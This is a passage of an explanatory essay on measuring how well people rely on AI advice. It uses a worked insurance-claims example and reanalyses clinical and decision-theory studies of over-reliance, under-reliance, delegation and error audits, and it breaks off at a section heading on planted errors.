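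| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | 101 ÷ (101 + 100) | 30 of 75 (40%) | When staff are right and the AI is wrong, how often do they hold on? |
| Switch fraction | (011 + 100) ÷ all initial disagreements | 165 of 250 (66%) | How often does contrary advice change their minds? |

The error pass-through rate measures how well staff protect against the AI's mistakes, and the rejection rate measures how often they introduce errors by rejecting its right advice. The AI gives nine times as much right advice as wrong, so the two percentages, which are very different, can't be compared directly. Staff catch 30 errors and introduce 55, so they do worse than the AI alone.

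An organisation can compute both rates from an ordinary log once it knows the right answers, because neither requires the initial decision. But the pass-through rate combines two kinds of failure. In 45 of the 70 claims, the clerk's initial decision was right and she changed it after seeing the advice. In the other 25, she had already made the same mistake, and the AI failed to correct it. Schemmer and colleagues consider this distinction ethically important, because in the first group the AI led a competent person to abandon a right answer, while in the second the person could not have solved the case alone.

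RAIR and RSR use only the cases in which the advice contradicted the person's initial decision. Their designers exclude cases of agreement partly because reliance is hard to observe in them. The other reason is that people occasionally change their answer even though the AI agreed with it. If both were wrong and the final decision is right, the change helped, but the designers regard it as collaboration and doubt that it counts as reliance.

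The two measures cast doubt on whether the insurer's staff can tell right advice from wrong. Staff overrode wrong advice far more often than right advice, but this difference came mostly from their initial decisions. Before seeing any advice, they already disagreed with 75 of the 100 wrong recommendations and only 175 of the 900 right ones. After seeing the advice they disagreed with, they switched to it in 68.6 per cent of the cases where it was right and 60 per cent of those where it was wrong. With so few cases, that gap could easily be chance. The staff can judge claims, but there is little sign that they can judge the advice. Teaching them where the AI tends to fail would probably do more good than training them to read files more carefully.

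Either measure is misleading without the other. A clerk who always switches to the AI's answer has a perfect RAIR and an RSR of zero, and a clerk who never switches has the reverse. Schemmer and colleagues therefore report the two together. They doubt anyone will reach 100 per cent on both, because some AI errors follow no pattern a person could recognise. Campagner and colleagues object that the two measures can only take the values 0 and 1 and so cannot be used to compare systems. That seems to be a misreading, since the insurer's scores are 40 and 68.6 per cent. A fairer objection is that both are scored with hindsight, so neither shows whether the clerk could have known at the time that she should switch.

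RSR is also based on few cases. Only 75 of the 1,000 claims count towards it, so an office of twenty clerks would have fewer than four per clerk, too few to compare individuals. Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing the cases. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI that was right 86 per cent of the time. Sixteen reviews picked at random would have included about two AI errors, so they chose eight that the AI got wrong and eight that it got right. This provided enough wrong advice to measure, but it lowered the AI's accuracy in the test to 50 per cent. Participants received no feedback during the main task and may not have noticed. Even so, the rates from such a test may not hold for people who use the same AI every day.

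### How far people move

The switch fraction is the crudest of the five measures. The insurer's 66 per cent includes 120 changes for the better and 45 for the worse, and would be the same if those figures were reversed. The measure is still useful when the right answer is unknown, because it needs only the two decisions and the advice. Campagner and colleagues use the same name for a different measure, which they also call deference strength and which divides the switches by all recommendations, not just by the disagreements. By that formula, the insurer's score is 16.5 per cent.

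For numerical estimates, right and wrong are too coarse, and researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final − initial| ÷ |advice − initial|

Suppose a clerk estimates a car repair at €3,000, the AI proposes €4,000, and she settles on €3,750. She has moved €750 of the €1,000 towards the advice, so the weight of the advice is 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. For a yes-or-no decision, the weight can only be 0 or 1, so it shows only whether she switched.

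Like the switch fraction, the formula does not include the correct answer. If the repair really cost €3,900, the clerk's error fell from €900 to €150. If it cost €3,200, her error rose from €200 to €550. The weight is 0.75 in both cases, so an organisation that knows the real cost should report the change in error beside the weight. The absolute values also hide the direction of the change. A clerk who reacted against the advice and went down to €2,250 would score 0.75 too. Campagner and colleagues interpret negative weights as discarded advice, but the formula they print can never give a negative result. Removing the absolute-value signs makes the weight negative when someone moves away from the advice.

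An average weight of 0.5 may mean that everyone moved halfway towards the advice, or that half the staff adopted it completely and the others ignored it. When the initial estimate and the advice are almost equal, a trivial change in the estimate can produce an enormous weight, and when they are identical the weight is undefined. Analysts have to decide how to treat such cases before they see the results.

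### Keeping the cases of agreement

Leaving out the 750 claims in which staff and AI agreed at the start makes RAIR and RSR easier to interpret, but it also leaves out 25 of the AI's 100 errors. A wrongly refused claim harms the customer even if the clerk had made the same mistake independently. Cabitza and colleagues keep all eight patterns. Their work builds on *AI Shall Have No Dominion* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023), which proposed measuring "technological dominance", an AI system's influence on people's judgements and decisions.

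Keeping every pattern can reveal failures that RAIR and RSR miss, because those measures count only cases where the person and the AI initially disagree. In one of the clinical studies, seven orthopaedists looked for fractures in spinal X-rays with an AI's help. According to Campagner and colleagues, those with little confidence in their own diagnoses changed their answers for the worse slightly more often than for the better. The main reason was pattern 110, in which the doctor and the AI were both right and the doctor then switched to a wrong answer. Perhaps these doctors doubted themselves so much that they trusted the AI less when it agreed with them. The study had only 84 decisions, so this finding depends on a handful of changed answers.

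To judge the cases of agreement, Cabitza and colleagues also ask people how confident they are before and after the advice. Their measure of appropriate reliance is

AR = (N011 + N101 + N001 + N000↓ + N111↑) ÷ N

where N011 is the number of cases with the pattern 011, and so on, and N is the number of all cases. The arrows refer to confidence. If the person and the AI were both right throughout, the case counts as a success only if the person became more confident. If all three answers were wrong, it counts as a success if the person became less confident, since the advice at least did not reassure them.

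The insurer never asked its staff how confident they were, but it can still work out the lowest and highest possible scores for appropriate reliance. The patterns 011 and 101 contribute 150 successes and the pattern 001 none. If nobody's confidence changed in the 750 cases where staff and the AI agreed, appropriate reliance is 15 per cent. If confidence moved in the right direction in all 750, it is 90 per cent. The same decisions can therefore score anywhere from 15 to 90 per cent. An expert who is already certain of a right answer cannot become surer, so the formula counts her sound decision as a failure. The more often people and AI agree, the more the score depends on confidence ratings rather than decisions.

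Cabitza and colleagues measure automation bias by comparing how often people were misled with how often they resisted:

automation bias = ln { [N100 ÷ (N − N100)] ÷ [N101 ÷ (N − N101)] }

This is a log-odds ratio, the natural logarithm of the ratio between two odds. The odds of an event are the number of times it happened divided by the number of times it did not. Zero means that people gave in to wrong advice as often as they resisted it, and positive values mean that they gave in more often. For the insurer the result is ln [(45 ÷ 955) ÷ (30 ÷ 970)], or about 0.42. Cabitza and colleagues' approximation for the variance gives a 95 per cent interval from −0.05 to 0.89, so the insurer could not rule out that its staff gave in and resisted equally often.

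"Self-anchoring bias", the tendency to stick to one's own answer when the advice is better, is calculated with the same formula, but with N010 in place of N100 and N011 in place of N101. The insurer's value is about −0.85, meaning that staff who were wrong usually switched to the AI's answer when the AI was right.

These biases are closely related to RSR and RAIR. When the patterns involved are a small part of all cases, automation bias is nearly the logarithm of (1 − RSR) ÷ RSR, which for the insurer is 0.41. Campagner and colleagues, who use the same ratio without the logarithm, argue that it is easier to interpret than RSR and can be estimated more precisely because it uses the whole sample. The second advantage is doubtful. The uncertainty comes almost entirely from the counts of 45 and 30, and adding hundreds of claims in which the AI was right gives no information about how staff respond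 when it is wrong. By their formula, the ratio equals 1 when RSR is one half and becomes infinite when RSR is 0, but they write that it equals 1 only when RSR is 0. A reader who followed the text would mistake an even split for complete reliance on the AI.

### Six studies of clinicians

Cabitza and colleagues applied these formulas to six simulation studies with more than 300 medical professionals. Twelve radiologists classified 120 knee scans, seven orthopaedists examined 12 X-rays, and 21 clinicians read 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs). Another 274 clinicians from across Europe took part in three endoscopy studies with 30 cases each. In all six, participants recorded a diagnosis in an online questionnaire, saw the AI's opinion and then gave a final diagnosis.

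The AI was right in roughly 70 to 80 per cent of cases. In most of the studies, the researchers simulated the AI and chose in advance which of its answers would be wrong. "Deference" here is the share of initial disagreements in which the clinician switched to the AI's answer, so it corresponds to the insurer's 66 per cent. The figure for the AI's accuracy in the ECG study comes from Campagner and colleagues.

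| Study | AI accuracy | Deference | Appropriate reliance | Automation bias | Self-anchoring bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 80% | 0.13 | 0.27 | −2.10 | 1.80 |
| Spinal X-ray | 78% | 0.44 | 0.39 | −2.00 | −1.30 |
| ECG | 70% | 0.32 | 0.17 | −1.50 | 0.20 |
| Endoscopy: bleeding risk | 80% | 0.30 | 0.30 | −1.60 | 0.40 |
| Endoscopy: inflammation | 80% | 0.26 | 0.26 | −1.70 | 0.70 |
| Endoscopy: ulcerative colitis | 80% | 0.27 | 0.35 | −1.20 | 0.80 |
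| Pooled | | 0.28 | 0.28 | −1.50 | 0.70 |

The paper's text gives different pooled biases from this table, −1.83 for automation bias and 0.56 for self-anchoring bias, and the paper does not explain the difference. For automation bias, weighting the six studies in the table by their precision gives about −1.6, so the table's −1.50 seems the better figure. With either set of figures, when clinicians were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer four to six times as often as they gave it up. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they rejected the correction nearly twice as often as they accepted it.

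The clinicians therefore had the opposite problem from the insurer's invented staff. They changed their answer to follow right advice in roughly a third of cases and wrong advice in fewer than a fifth, so they could tell the two apart to some extent, but they mostly kept their first opinion. Cabitza and colleagues conclude that ignoring right advice was the more common and more harmful fault, and that the usual concern with over-reliance needs correcting.

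The evidence for under-reliance is weaker than the pooled figure suggests. The pooled analysis reports it in every study except the X-ray one, but the 95 per cent intervals for the ECG study and the endoscopy study of bleeding risk include zero, which leaves three studies with clear evidence. Deference also varies so much between studies, from 13 to 44 per cent, that the average describes none of them well. The set-up may also encourage people to stick to their answers. A doctor who has just written down a diagnosis, in a study of how she uses AI, is probably harder to sway than one who sees the advice first at the end of a night shift. The results are good evidence that under-reliance is common among clinicians in such experiments, but much weaker evidence that it is common in hospitals.

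Accuracy rose in every study, by 1 percentage point for the knee scans and by 9 for the X-rays. The average gain is given as 2 points in the abstract and 3.5 in the results section. In the X-ray study and one of the endoscopy studies, clinicians improved even though the AI was, on average, less accurate than they were. This can happen when the AI and the clinicians make errors on different cases and the clinicians follow the AI's advice when it is correct.

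The pooled appropriate reliance of 0.28, which Cabitza and colleagues grade as poor, needs the most caution. The AI contradicted the clinicians' first opinion in only 27 per cent of cases. Even if clinicians had handled all of those correctly, nearly all further successes would have had to come from cases where the AI agreed with them and their confidence moved in the right direction. In many of the remaining 72 per cent of cases, clinicians presumably gave a right answer, saw the AI confirm it, and felt no different, so the score does not mean that they relied on the AI wrongly in all of them.

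### Agreement without influence

Campagner and colleagues analyse largely the same data to argue that people can agree with an AI without being influenced by it. They report 330 clinicians and about 15,000 decisions, but the clinician counts for the individual studies add up to 314. About 12,000 of the decisions come from endoscopy, so the overall averages mostly describe endoscopists.

Their "influence index" measures how much more people agree with the AI after seeing its advice. It is the final decisions' agreement with the AI minus the initial decisions' agreement with the AI, with both corrected for the agreement expected by chance. In the claims example, raw agreement rises from 75 to 91.5 per cent. If approvals and refusals are equally common throughout, chance alone would give 50 per cent agreement, so the corrected figures are 0.50 and 0.83, and the index is 0.33.

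The knee and X-ray studies show why the distinction between agreement and influence matters. Final diagnoses matched the AI in 71 per cent of cases in the knee study and 72 per cent in the X-ray study, so the two groups of doctors would look alike in a log of final decisions. But the influence index was 0.27 for the X-rays and zero for the knee scans. The radiologists in the knee study agreed with the AI about as often at the start as at the end, and its advice changed very little. The exact zero is puzzling because every subgroup of these radiologists had a positive index, though a small one, between 0.03 and 0.18.

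The index rises whether people adopt right or wrong advice, so a high index doesn't mean that the influence did any good. Campagner and colleagues sometimes overlook this and describe the index as evidence of better decisions. In the X-ray study, the unconfident orthopaedists had the highest index, 0.46, but ended up slightly less accurate than they began. An organisation would also need RAIR and RSR to learn whether its staff were taking right or wrong advice.

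A second measure, "appropriate influence", compares appropriate reliance with the level expected by chance. It was −0.05 overall and −0.59 for the knee scans, which Campagner and colleagues interpret as reliance well below chance. But their model of chance assumes that confidence either rises or falls, with equal probability. A radiologist whose confidence stays the same can score below chance even if all her diagnoses are right.

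Confidence probably also explains why the two papers disagree about appropriate reliance. For endoscopy, Campagner and colleagues put it at 0.51, and Cabitza and colleagues at 0.26 to 0.35. Judging by the other rates Campagner and colleagues report, clinicians responded rightly to contrary advice in about 14 per cent of all endoscopy decisions and agreed with the AI at the outset in about 75 per cent. Adding half of the 75 to the 14 gives roughly 51, which matches their score. The same calculation for the ECGs gives 52, also the published figure. So it looks as if Campagner and colleagues counted half of the cases of initial agreement as successes where they did not use confidence ratings. If so, about three quarters of the 0.51 comes from an assumption about confidence.

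The ECG study also shows that the result depends on which answer counts as the initial one. Participants gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's, answered again, then read an explanation and answered a third time. Campagner and colleagues report that novices changed their answer in 25 per cent of cases after plain advice and in 5 per cent after advice with an explanation, and conclude that explanations made people hold more firmly to their own opinions. However, the drop suggests that they compared the third answer with the second, by which time the novices who were open to persuasion had already switched.

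### Late, disputed and partial answers

All of these measures require a right answer, and many organisations learn it late or never. A bank does not find out whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan. An insurer that investigates only overrides would learn that 30 of its 85 overrides corrected an error, but nothing about the 70 errors that staff let through. Finding the right answer for a random sample of claims avoids this bias but makes the estimate less precise. A sample of 200 claims would contain about 20 wrong recommendations. If staff let through 14 of them, the pass-through rate would still be 70 per cent, but with a 95 per cent interval from about 48 to 85.

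Experts can also disagree about the right answer or get it wrong, and this matters more as the AI improves. Suppose the AI errs in 2 per cent of claims and the reviewers who establish the right answer err in another 2 per cent, independently of the AI. About half of the apparent AI errors would then be reviewer errors, and a clerk who accepted the AI's good advice in those cases would be wrongly scored as over-relying on it. Most of these scoring mistakes could be removed if a second reviewer decided every claim in which the first contradicted the AI, without knowing either's answer.

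Advice that is partly right does not fit the eight patterns. The AI may be right that the insurer should pay for a repair but wrong about the amount, or it may recommend refusal for a reason that would fail on appeal. One remedy is to score the parts as separate decisions, with the yes or no in one table and the weight of advice for the amount in another. Decisions with three or more possible answers cause a related problem. A clerk may reject the AI's wrong answer and choose a different wrong one. This counts as an error passed through, even though she did not follow the AI. Raees and Papangelis point out that researchers have tried these measures mostly on tasks where people accept or reject advice and the right answer is fixed.

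The position paper *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) grants that measures of reliance can be meaningful in simple scenarios, but argues that optimising for them ignores ways in which AI fails to benefit patients and ways in which clinicians use it successfully. For example, a doctor might reject the AI's diagnosis but look again at the part of the image it marked, and find something else there. Under the eight patterns, she would count as relying on herself, even though the AI helped her. This is a good reason to talk to the people being scored, but it does not make the scores wrong for a task as simple as approving or refusing a claim.

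The most common obstacle is that the software never prompts staff for an initial decision. Without one, an organisation can compute the error pass-through rate and the rejection rate, but none of the measures that depend on disagreement. Asking staff for an initial decision on a random tenth of claims would limit the extra work and the disruption to their habits, but only about seven or eight in every 1,000 claims would then count towards RSR. The insurer would need about 10,000 claims to collect the 75 in the example.

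## Deciding how much reliance would have been right

Anyone who sensibly follows a good adviser will sometimes follow wrong advice. The rates in the previous section don't account for this, because they are based on how each decision turned out.

Judging by outcomes can also lead to contradictory conclusions about the same people. The insurer's staff end up right in 87.5 per cent of claims and the AI alone is right in 90 per cent, so they would have done better to follow it every time, which suggests under-reliance. But 70 of their 125 wrong decisions matched wrong advice and only 55 came from rejecting right advice, which suggests over-reliance. Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman noticed the same contradiction in published studies and proposed a solution in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They ask whether following the AI was the best choice given the information available,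 so a choice that meets this standard doesn't count as a mistake even if it turns out wrong.

### The best bet on each claim

To apply this to the 1,000 claims, we need to know what staff could see. Suppose the screen shows a flag whenever the AI could not read a document in full. The 250 claims on which staff and AI initially disagreed then divide as follows.

| Disagreements | AI right | Staff right | Total |
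|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary claims | 160 | 30 | 190 |
| Flagged claims | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| All | 175 | 75 | 250 |

The reliance level is the switch fraction from the previous section, the share of disagreements that end in the AI's favour. For the staff it is 165 of 250, or 66 per cent. Whether that is too high or too low depends on what an ideal decision-maker would have done, and Guo and colleagues define two standards for judging this. The rational baseline is the better of two blanket policies, always following the AI or never following it. For the insurer, the better policy is always following the AI, which gives 90 per cent.

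The rational benchmark is the best result possible for someone who sees everything on the screen, knows how often staff and the AI are right in each kind of case, and chooses between their answers accordingly. When the two disagree on an ordinary claim, the AI is right 84 per cent of the time, so she follows it. On flagged claims it is right only 25 per cent of the time, so she keeps the initial decision. She therefore gets 160 of the ordinary disagreements and 45 of the flagged ones right. With the 725 claims that staff and the AI both got right, that makes 930 correct decisions, or 93.0 per cent. She follows the AI in 190 of the 250 disagreements, so the appropriate reliance level is 76 per cent.

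Guo and colleagues call reliance above the appropriate level over-reliance and reliance below it under-reliance. At 66 per cent, the insurer's staff under-rely, even though their error pass-through rate is 70 per cent. This is possible because even the ideal decision-maker, with only this flag to go by, lets through 55 of the AI's 100 errors. These are the 30 wrong recommendations she accepts on ordinary claims and the 25 errors that staff and AI share, which she has no way to spot.

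### Following too rarely and following in the wrong cases

Staff fall 55 claims short of the benchmark, for two reasons. They follow the AI too rarely, and they follow it in the wrong cases. To separate the two, Guo and colleagues imagine someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the staff do but picks the best cases for it. She would take all 165 from the ordinary claims and keep the initial decision in the other 25 ordinary claims and all 60 flagged ones:

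725 + 165 × (160 ÷ 190) + 25 × (30 ÷ 190) + 45 ≈ 913

| Quantity | Claims right | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rational benchmark | 930 | 93.0% |
| Best result at the staff's own reliance level | 913 | 91.3% |
| Rational baseline (AI alone) | 900 | 90.0% |
| What staff achieved | 875 | 87.5% |

The reliance loss is the gap between the first two rows, about 17 claims. The discrimination loss is the gap between 913 and 875, about 38 claims. Discrimination here means telling apart the cases in which the AI is the better choice from those in which it isn't. So about two thirds of the combined loss comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues report each loss divided by the gap between benchmark and baseline, here 30 claims, which gives 0.57 and 1.26. The sum exceeds 1 because the staff did worse than the AI alone.

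The reliance level means little without the losses. A team that followed the AI in all 60 flagged disagreements and in 130 ordinary ones would match the appropriate level of 76 per cent exactly, but would be right in only about 86 per cent of claims, fewer than the actual staff. If staff and AI were equally likely to be right in every dispute, a team could be far from the "appropriate" level and lose nothing. Guo and colleagues therefore measure both faults by the results lost, not by the distance from the right level.

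Telling staff to trust the AI more would recover far fewer than 17 claims. A perfect judge of cases would lose 17 by following the AI too rarely, but the staff are not perfect judges. They rejected the AI's advice in 85 disagreements. If they had followed it in 25 of those, chosen at random, they would have reached the right reliance level and gained about seven claims. Teaching them to follow the AI unless they see the flag would recover all 55. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) makes a similar distinction between people's ability to tell good advice from bad and their general inclination to take it. It shows that when person and AI are equally accurate, people do best with no inclination either way.

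### Three published experiments, analysed again

The flag makes the benchmark easy to calculate. In real experiments, each case may be a unique text, and a single case can't show how often the AI is right in cases like it. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate a lower and an upper estimate of the benchmark. For the lower one, they group similar cases and check that the rates found in one part of the data hold in another. For the upper one, they treat every case as its own category, so the ideal decision-maker in effect knows the answer.

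The upper estimate relies on hindsight again, because it assumes the ideal decision-maker would be right whenever the staff or the AI had been. For the insurer, it would be 97.5 per cent. The reliance loss would shrink to 10 claims and the discrimination loss would grow from 38 to 90. Guo and colleagues use the upper estimate for their main results but say the lower one supports the same conclusions, so the direction of their findings is more trustworthy than the size of the discrimination losses.

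The first experiment, by Lai and Tan, asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Lai and Tan concluded that people decided better, and accepted more advice, when the AI gave them more information. On reanalysis, the AI alone beat the assisted participants in almost every condition, and even an ideal decision-maker would have gained very little from the human judgements, so the experiment could hardly have shown people improving on the AI. Participants who were told the AI's overall accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than those who saw the influential words highlighted. Guo and colleagues suggest that the accuracy figure helped people see when the AI was more likely to be right than they were. But the figure was the same for every review, so it can only have helped people who also considered how sure they were of their own answer.

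In the second experiment, Bansal and colleagues gave people questions from the American law school admission test and an AI about as accurate as they were. People with the AI did better than either alone, but explanations of its answers did not improve results further. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had caused over-reliance. Guo and colleagues agree that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but find that this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so making people generally more suspicious of it would not have helped much.

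Fogliato and colleagues had people predict whether defendants would be arrested again. One group saw the AI's prediction from the start, and the other made their own predictions first. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. In the reanalysis, those who predicted first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Writing down a first judgement may therefore bring people's reliance closer to the right level without helping them see when the AI is wrong. This comparison is uncertain because people who saw the AI's prediction from the start never recorded their own, so their reliance level presumably depends on an estimate of what they would have predicted.

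### When nobody recorded an initial decision

Most offices have the same gap in their records. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, start from three figures that an ordinary log can supply once the right answers are known: the AI's accuracy, the share of its advice that people accept, and the accuracy of the final decisions. For decisions with two possible answers, they show that each acceptance rate limits how good or bad the final decisions can be. When people accept a larger share of advice than the share that is right, the limits are

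acceptance + AI accuracy − 100% ≤ final accuracy ≤ 100% + AI accuracy − acceptance

The insurer's staff accept 91.5 per cent of the advice and override the other 85 recommendations. Depending on which 85 they override, they could be right in anything from 81.5 to 98.5 per cent of claims. Overriding 85 at random would make them right in 83.2 per cent. They are right in 87.5 per cent, mostly because of their initial decisions, which the range and the random figure don't take into account.

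A related result on under-reliance is that people can beat the AI only if they accept a share of its advice greater than 2 × AI accuracy − 100%. With an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time, a team that accepts 80 per cent or less of its advice cannot do better than the AI alone, however well it chooses which recommendations to override. At 98 per cent accuracy, the threshold is 96 per cent. Over-reliance has no such cut-off, because even a team that overrides one recommendation a year does better than the AI alone if that recommendation was wrong.

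Schoeffer and colleagues say people over-rely when the share of advice they accept exceeds the share that is right. By that definition the insurer's staff over-rely slightly, because they accept 91.5 per cent of the advice and 90 per cent of it is right. The ideal decision-maker in the claims example, who accepts 94 per cent, would over-rely even more. By Guo and colleagues' definition, however, the staff under-rely. The definitions conflict because Schoeffer and colleagues compare people with someone who recognises every AI error, while Guo and colleagues compare them with someone who knows only what is on the screen. The second standard is fairer to staff, who can't be expected to catch an error when nothing on the screen warns them of it.

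To compare studies, Schoeffer and colleagues place the final accuracy on a scale from 0, the worst result possible at that acceptance rate, to 1, the best. The insurer's staff score 0.35. The formula for the score includes the AI's accuracy, although they write that accuracy does not influence the score. When people accept a larger share of the advice than the share that is correct, overriding at random scores 1 minus the AI's accuracy, expressed as a fraction. One experiment they analyse scored 0.29 where chance would give 0.33, and another scored 0.53 where chance would give 0.43. Measured against chance, the second group still did better, but the gap is smaller than the one between the raw scores.

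They also calculate how often someone could outperform the AI by luck. If an AI is right in seven of ten cases and someone accepts seven of its ten recommendations at random, there is an 18 per cent chance that the final decisions will be more accurate than the AI's. In a pilot project with ten cases per person, a few people who were guessing would therefore look like experts.

### Why radiologists gained nothing from a better adviser

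An ideal decision-maker can always ignore advice, so it can never make her worse off. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) proves this formally and concludes that when people do worse with an AI, the cause must be how they combine its information with their own. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, looked for that cause in an experiment with 227 professional radiologists.

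The radiologists read chest X-rays and gave the probability of various abnormalities. Sometimes they also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved theirs 18 per cent closer to it but did not make them more accurate on average. The advice helped when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and did harm when the AI was uncertain, and these effects cancelled out. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, did help the radiologists.

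Agarwal and colleagues describe how people combine the two sources with the formula

log-odds after advice = *b* × AI evidence + *d* × log-odds before advice

An ideal radiologist has *b* = *d* = 1 and counts the AI's prediction as evidence only for what it adds to her own reading. The estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*, so the radiologists gave the AI much too little weight. They also treated its prediction as an independent second opinion, although both readings came from the same X-ray. In 22.5 per cent of the readings where the researchers could check this, the prediction pointed one way when taken as independent evidence and the other way after allowing for what the radiologist had already seen. In those cases the advice made the radiologists less accurate. A reliance level would show only that they followed the AI too little, and telling them to follow it more could make their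 second mistake worse.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to assign each case to the AI, to a radiologist, or to a radiologist with the AI's advice. If a missed diagnosis is serious enough, radiologists should take part in about half the cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. Dividing the insurance claims between the AI and staff would also work well. If the AI decided every ordinary claim and staff decided every flagged claim without advice, 93 per cent of decisions would be right, which equals the benchmark.

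The experiment limits how far this result generalises. The AI was an image classifier published in 2019, and "accurate" means in agreement with a panel of five specialists, who may be wrong. The radiologists had an introduction to the AI and 50 example cases, but no long experience with it. Even so, 48 per cent of them improved with its help, and more might improve with training. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for generative AI.

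### Handing over a whole task

An insurer that lets the AI decide all ordinary claims is delegating, and it has to decide whether to delegate before it knows which claims will come in. Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask when delegating is rational. They consider how accurate the AI's beliefs are, how closely its goals match the delegator's, and its "reach", meaning the problems and options it has access to.

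A person can rationally hand over every possible decision to an agent only under extreme conditions. Even if the agent shares her goals, she must be ready to adopt its expectations completely, so that whenever she learns it expects some quantity to be at least *t*, she expects at least *t* herself. If its goals may differ from hers, they must still match almost perfectly. Hardly any adviser, human or artificial, would meet these conditions. Delegating one kind of task is much easier to justify, because the agent only has to do better on average over the cases likely to arise. The insurer can have good reason to hand over ordinary claims but not flagged ones.

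Accuracy doesn't always make up for different goals. In one example, Alice must decide whether to open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. She always opens it, and expects to gain 2. Bob can rule out one of the values before he decides, but he overvalues opening the box by 4 or undervalues it by 3, with equal probability. If he decides for her, she expects to gain about 1.92, slightly less than if she decides herself, because his distorted goals reduce her expected gain by more than his better information raises it.

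Herrmann and colleagues also give an example in which Alice must decide whether to open a box containing −$400, $25, $100 or $225. They say she should pay Bob, who is better informed but more cautious, $50 to decide for her. This appears to be a mistake. Bob's information makes opening the box worthwhile only when it rules out the $400 loss, which happens one time in four, so it is worth about $29 on average, less than the $50 fee. The scoring method they propose also penalises a missed gain twice, by counting it as a loss and by leaving it out of the gains. An organisation that wants to use their approach would do better to compare expected payoffs directly.

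Delegating to an AI can be justified even when it judges no better than a person, if it can work where or when people can't. For example, an AI that settles small claims at midnight, when no clerk is at work, may be worth using even if it is only as accurate as the staff. But this wider use can also expose it to kinds of cases that nobody tested it on.

### Costs, reasons and skill

All these calculations require known outcomes and enough cases of each kind, and those of Guo and colleagues also require initial decisions. The AI was right in 15 of the 60 flagged disagreements, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 16 to 37 per cent. The whole interval is well below half, so the rule for flagged claims is sound. But an analyst who tries fifty features of a claim will by chance find a few that seem to predict AI errors, so the insurer should pick its flag on one set of claims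 and test it on another. The ideal decision-maker knows all these rates, so if nobody told the staff that the AI does badly on flagged claims, much of the discrimination loss is their employer's fault.

The calculations also require agreement on how bad each kind of error is. So far, every wrong decision has counted equally. Suppose the AI recommends refusing an ordinary claim that a clerk would pay, and that the AI is right in 160 of 190 such disputes. Following it every time prevents 160 wrong payments and causes 30 wrong refusals. If a wrong refusal is more than 5.3 times as bad as a wrong payment, the clerk should pay the claim even though the AI is probably right. A clerk who follows the AI in only some of these disputes is therefore under-relying on it if the two errors are equally bad, but over-relying on it if wrong refusals are that much worse. Agarwal and colleagues inferred the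 relative weight of each error from radiologists' own recommendations and found that the typical radiologist treated a false alarm as half as bad as a missed abnormality. That ratio reflects the radiologists' priorities, which their patients might not share.

A more basic objection is that an organisation owes people more than correct decisions. A customer whose claim the insurer refuses can expect a reason that concerns her claim. "The AI is right in 84 per cent of such disputes" is a good reason for the insurer's policy, but she cannot learn from it what was wrong with her claim, or contest it with evidence about her own case. Staff who no longer decide ordinary claims may also lose the knowledge that makes them useful on flagged ones, and they would then win fewer than the 45 flagged disputes they win now.

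A defender of the approach can reply that these goods can be weighed against accuracy. If staff decided a random tenth of ordinary claims by themselves to stay in practice, accuracy would fall from 93 to 91.7 per cent, or about 13 more wrong decisions in every 1,000. The insurer can then discuss whether the practice is worth that loss. It could lose less accuracy by having staff decide those claims and then using the AI's answer, though people whose answers never count may stop trying. The reply is sound within its limits, because organisations make such trade-offs anyway and make them better when they can see the figures.

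Weighing losses against correct decisions works less well for skill than the example suggests, because a loss of skill may take years to appear and nobody has a figure for it when the decision has to be made. For the duty to give reasons, this kind of weighing may be wrong altogether. If the customer has a right to an explanation, the insurer cannot make up for withholding it by deciding thirteen other claims correctly. It can instead treat the duty as a fixed condition and look for the best rule that satisfies it. The benchmark will then be lower, and staff who read every refusal before it goes out will no longer appear to be wasting the AI's advice.

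## Testing reviewers with planted errors and without the AI

Whatever standard an organisation sets for its staff, it has to see how they treat wrong advice, and a good AI gives little of it. Suppose the insurer audits 100 claims and finds that the AI erred in ten and that staff let seven of those errors through. The error pass-through rate is 70 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval runs from about 40 to 89 per cent, so staff might catch most of the AI's errors or hardly any.

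The number of AI errors needed for a more precise estimate is roughly

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

where *p* is the expected pass-through rate and *d* the margin of error. For a rate of 70 per cent and a margin of 10 points, *n* is about 81. If the AI errs in 10 per cent of claims, the insurer has to audit about 810 claims to find that many errors. If it errs in 2 per cent, the number rises to 4,050. Those figures give one rate for the whole office. A separate rate for each of twenty clerks, with the same margin, would take 16,200 audited claims at the higher error rate and 81,000 at the lower.

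Comparisons over time also require many AI errors. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the pass-through rate from 70 to 50 per cent, the insurer needs about 93 errors before the change and another 93 after it. These should be spread across many clerks. If three people handled all of them, the insurer would learn little about the other seventeen.

In a planted-error test, the organisation puts advice it knows is wrong into the workflow, under safeguards, and checks whether reviewers catch it. Because the testers know the right answers beforehand, they need only prepare 81 cases instead of auditing 4,050 to find errors.

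### How to plant an error

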